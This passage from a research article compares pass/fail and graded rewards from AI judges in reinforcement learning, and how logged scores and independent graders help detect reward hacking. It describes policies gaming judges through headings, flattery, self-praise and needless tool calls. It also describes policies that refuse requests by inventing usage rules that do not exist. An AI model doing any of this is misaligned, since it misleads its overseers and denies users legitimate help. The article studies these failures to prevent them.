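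The cost depends on how far a policy's scores are from the cutoff. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, the number of answers needed to estimate each reward's slope with a standard error of 10% is:

| Mean score | Raw score | Pass/fail, cutoff 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 6 | 200 | 410 |
| 7 | 200 | 60 |

These figures come from a calculation that subtracts the average reward as a baseline. At a mean of 5, pass/fail needs 21 times as many answers as the raw score. At a mean of 7, it needs fewer than a third as many as the raw score, because very high and very low scores make the raw estimate noisier. So Verma's advice makes most sense for hard prompts, where a cutoff also protects least against exploits.

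The cutoff also limits how good the policy can become when the score is accurate. In the experiment with boxes around objects, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison with four different numbers of samples per prompt. More samples didn't help the pass/fail runs catch up with the graded runs at the stricter levels of overlap. The graded runs also used a different training algorithm, so the gap may not be entirely due to the reward. The score in that task had no bias to exploit, so there was no exploitation for a cutoff to prevent.

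Verma describes a case where a graded reward failed. A search agent was rewarded for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. This solved the problem of identical rewards, but the agent began making needless calls to its search tool and its training collapsed. Verma prefers graded rewards that measure exactly what the developer wants, such as box overlap, which rules out a biased judge's scores.

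For tasks with several steps, Verma suggests a compromise in which graded bonuses are given only if the policy completes the whole task or makes verified progress. An agent then can't collect bonuses for filling in fields on a web form it never submits. But if bonuses depend only on success, a policy that never succeeds still learns nothing from them. The design also lets rewards differ among passing answers again, so if the bonus came from a biased judge's score, an exploit that scored 10 would get more reward than honest work that scored 8.

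A weaker signal can also make a pass/fail reward look safer than it is, because slower training delays exploits and real improvements alike. Slower learning could explain part of the delay that Zhang and colleagues found, since they measured it in training samples. Comparing the policies at the same level of real improvement would show whether it does. Slow learning is a less convincing explanation for Chen and colleagues' main result, because their pass/fail policy reduced incorrect claims more than the VeriScore policy did while losing less general ability.

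### What a direct test would need

Many experiments show that policies exploit graded scores, but without a pass/fail version of the same judge they can't show whether a cutoff would help. One example is the maths experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had access to the correct answers, gave scores from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training under different conditions.

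| Policy size | Before training | 1–5 judge, no penalty | 1–5 judge, KL penalty | 1–5 judge, gradient penalty | Rule-based reward, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% | 52.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Comparing this with the 72.9% under the rule-based reward doesn't isolate the effect of a cutoff, because the rule-based grader was also far more accurate than the judge. It was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and added a bonus for the right format. If the brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge earned a 5, they would have passed at any cutoff.

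With the same judge, a KL penalty raised the larger policy's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. A gradient penalty, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in the weights, raised it to 67.8%. A test of pass/fail rewards therefore has to control these settings, because their effects could easily exceed that of the cutoff.

Of the experiments described here, Chen and colleagues' VeriScore run with a cutoff comes closest to the right design, but it used only one cutoff. A fuller test would train policies on one judge's raw score, a capped version of that score and several cutoffs, and repeat each run with different random seeds. It would also report easy and hard prompts separately, since the theory predicts that a cutoff helps on one and can hurt on the other.

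Choosing an independent grader is hard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from 0 to 9 and graded the results with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' training rewards rose while the larger model's grades eventually fell, as expected if the policies were exploiting those judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges received high grades from the larger model too.

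Those high grades were misleading because the policies had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. This worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the default judge for a well-known benchmark on which an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. gpt-oss-120b may have shared the smaller judges' weaknesses, since it supplied the scores and reasoning used to train them, but GPT-4.1 had no such role.

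A second language model may therefore miss the same exploits as the first. Maths and programming problems with known answers are a safer test, because a program can check the results while a biased language model supplies the training reward.

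## What does a pass/fail record hide from the people running the training?

A pass/fail record shows how many outputs reached the cutoff, but not how far each one was from it. Suppose three training runs each produce eight answers to the same prompts, and a judge scores them out of 10 with a cutoff of 7.

| Run | Scores | Passes | Scores from 5 up to 7 | Passes that would survive losing a point |
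|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 6.5, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.5, 4, 5.5, 6.25, 7.75, 8.5, 9.25, 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5.5, 6, 6.5, 6.75, 7.25, 7.5, 7.75, 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All three runs have the same record, with four fails and four passes on the same prompts. But if every answer gets the extra point for using headings, three of the four passes in each of runs A and B are deserved, but only one in run C is. A developer who kept only the verdicts couldn't know this.

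### Stretching the scores around the cutoff

Run B's scores are 1.5 times as far from 7 as run A's, and run C's are half as far. Cole calls this kind of change a *stretch*. It multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number, so no score crosses the cutoff and no verdict changes.

If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a stretch multiplies both $\mu-7$ and $\sigma$ by the same number, so the pass rate, $\Phi((\mu-7)/\sigma)$, doesn't change. Adding a middle grade for scores from 5 up to 7 makes the difference visible:

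| Mean | Standard deviation | Pass | Middle grade | Below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 50.0% |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 84.0% | 0.1% |

The two boundaries are enough to recover the whole curve. In the first row, 15.9% of scores are at least 7, which means $(\mu-7)/\sigma = -1$, and 84.1% are at least 5, which means $(\mu-5)/\sigma = 1$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2/\sigma = 2$, so $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 6$. The boundary at 7 alone would give only one equation for two unknowns.

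Cole proves the general version for a judge that grades several criteria, such as soundness and presentation, when the hidden scores are jointly normal. Two sets of hidden scores produce identical pass/fail records exactly when one can be turned into the other by stretching each criterion's scores by its own factor. The record also includes how often each pair of criteria passes together, but this doesn't reveal the factors. With three grades instead of two, and fixed boundaries between them, each factor has to be 1.

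Adding a fourth or fifth grade doesn't remove any more stretch. But every criterion needs its own middle grade, because scores on any criterion that stays pass/fail can still stretch unnoticed. If the scores aren't normally distributed, a middle grade still helps, but it only shows changes that cross a boundary, so an answer that moves from 5.2 to 6.8 keeps the same grade.

### How visible is a stretch in practice?

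Cole tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on MATH and on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded each answer on seven criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the pass/fail version counted 0 and 0.5 as fails. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early answers from each set of problems, then stretched one criterion at a time, which gave 14 constructed stretches across the two sets.

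All 14 were invisible in the pass/fail record, as the theorem implies. With three grades, a stretch of 1.5 changed the distribution of grades every time, moving between about 2.3% and about 11.5% of the probability from some combinations of grades to others. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time using 1,024 answers, the number the policy generated in a single training step.

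That figure is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch. A developer would have to estimate what normal training looks like and wouldn't know which change to expect. Cole also stretched individual scores without using the fitted curves, and the three-grade record again showed the change.

### What a middle grade still misses

Even with a continuous score, the people running the training can't distinguish real improvement from a trick that has the same effect on every criterion. In Cole's model, each criterion responds to overall quality with its own sensitivity. Suppose a real improvement raises the soundness score by 0.8 and the presentation score by 0.4. A trick that raises only presentation would look unusual, but a flattering style that raises both scores by those amounts would look the same as the real improvement.

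Cole constructed two policies that earned the same reward and had identical frequencies for all 2,187 possible combinations of grades, even though their predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points. When Cole altered one policy slightly so that the match was no longer exact, the same kind of idealized test detected the difference about 94% of the time.

Neither blind spot has turned up naturally. Cole ran four searches through training outputs for a selection that would lower accuracy while the record still looked like ordinary improvement, and found no exact case. The closest raised the reward by 3.07 points while accuracy fell by 4.40, just short of the five-point loss the search required. In another, selecting for better presentation also raised accuracy. The searches covered limited pools of outputs, so they don't rule out such a case in another run. In ten further runs, Cole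 deliberately rewarded presentation and penalized soundness. The grades in all ten departed from the pattern expected of ordinary improvement, so some exploitation is visible in the judge's own record. But a departure isn't proof of exploitation, because real progress on one criterion can also cause it.

We can also expect few stretches under a pass/fail reward. In the earlier model where training adjusts the mean and spread of the scores, training moves the policy around a circle centered on the cutoff. A stretch moves the policy directly toward or away from the center, which doesn't change the pass rate, so the reward gives no incentive for it. A stretch could still occur as a side effect of a length penalty or of training on other prompts.

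The model fits only some tasks. On MATH and SciBench, it predicted how grades would change during training much better than assuming no change, though its errors were well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it did worse than assuming no change (an error of 0.142 against 0.106). Cole suggests that the medical tasks are so varied that training affects each criterion separately. This failure matters because developers are most likely to need a language model as the judge when the task is open-ended advice.

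The theorem also requires the boundaries between grades to stay fixed. On both MATH and SciBench, the estimated boundaries moved by more than sampling noise could explain, even after Cole allowed for ordinary improvement. If a judge becomes stricter about what counts as partly correct, its grades can falsely indicate a stretch.

### The reward and the record are separate choices

Cole recommends asking the judge whether each criterion is fully, partly or not met, and rewarding the policy with 1, 0.5 or 0. The theorem supports recording the middle grade, but it doesn't show that also rewarding it makes training safer. That depends on whether policies exploit graded rewards more than pass/fail ones.

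In the normal example, where scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the average reward under the 1, 0.5, 0 scheme is 0.50. Raising the mean to 6.5 and reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 increases the average reward to 0.58, although no more answers pass. A policy could get that increase by improving its worst answers or by adding headings to them. If the developer records the middle grade but doesn't reward it, the change is still visible in the log, but the policy gets no extra reward for it.

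Recording the score without rewarding it takes little extra work. The judge scores an answer 7.4, the training program saves the 7.4, and the policy receives a 1. Common training software already separates the two. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to software for building training tasks, includes a judge that rates answers from 0 to 10. It explains that developers can log the score of each part of a reward "without changing the reward the optimiser sees". (The software's ready-made threshold isn't a pass/fail reward, however. It returns 0 below the threshold but the original score above it, so a 9 would still earn more than a 7.)

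The mean and standard deviation of a batch's scores can hide an exploit. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training program, the program records both for each reward function, separately from the weighted total. But a batch with half its scores at 5 and half at 9 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and a bell curve can have the same values. Only the individual scores show that the batch contains two distinct kinds of answer, one of which might be an exploit.

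Verma recommends saving one line per output, with its full text, the training step, the total reward, each component of the reward and the version of the grading code. If this takes too much space, Verma suggests logging every output during evaluation and a sample during training. The text is at least as important as the score, because a developer can grade it again later with a better judge. Su's checks on the formatting exploit, for example, required the full responses.

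A judge that only answers yes or no produces no score to record. Also asking it for a score may change its verdicts, and therefore the reward. To avoid this, developers could request scores in a separate call, perhaps for only a sample of the outputs.

### What logged scores can reveal

Scores are most informative when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the mean score on a hard prompt rises from 3 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 7. Among 1,024 answers, the expected number of passes rises from about 0 to 1, which is easy to miss, while the number scoring at least 5 rises from 23 to 163. The developer can read some of those answers and check whether they are better or just have more headings, well before answers to the prompt regularly earn a reward.

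The people running the training still can't tell honest passes from exploits by their scores, and an exploit that always scores 10 would look like the safest pass in the log.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how much a log can reveal, using the six runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a planted bonus. A monitor that examined outputs from one step at a time missed the exploitation in three runs. When it was also given the scores, it still missed three, and its estimates of when exploitation began in the others were less accurate.

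An AI agent that could search the whole log, compare early outputs with late ones and run its own calculations found the exploitation in all six runs. Its best version estimated when the exploitation began with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six runs but dated the start less accurately. This suggests that a log is most useful for showing how outputs change over time, and that a score beside a single output adds little. The comparison didn't measure false alarms, because every run contained exploitation. It also used graded rewards, so it didn't test a pass/fail log.

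### Why someone else still has to grade the outputs

A more detailed record from a biased judge still contains the judge's bias. Verma points out that the reward goes up when a policy games it, so the reward can't show whether it is being exploited.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion on a list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising until about the end of training, while the stronger models' grades leveled off much earlier.

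The researchers then looked at criteria the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% at the end. With a more accurate training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On the separate HealthBench test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but its training reward gave no sign that training should have stopped.

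Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They showed the policy the grading criteria, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the criteria. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the stronger models' grades, and it stopped shrinking at about the time those grades peaked. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the stronger models' grades only approximate quality.

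Independent graders can also miss a problem if they use the same narrow criteria as the training judge. In the medical run with the more accurate judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded against the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate, and the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

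Using more language models adds less independence than their number suggests. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

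The study with planted bonuses gives another reason to include some checks that don't rely on language models. A policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instructions with verifiable results, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that its habits happened to suit that judge.

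Independent checks can be much smaller than the training run. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 outputs against known correct answers every ten steps, while the training judge graded 2,560. Without known answers, a developer could have experts grade a sample of passes. Saved scores would help the developer choose that sample, which should include high-scoring passes as well as those just above the cutoff.
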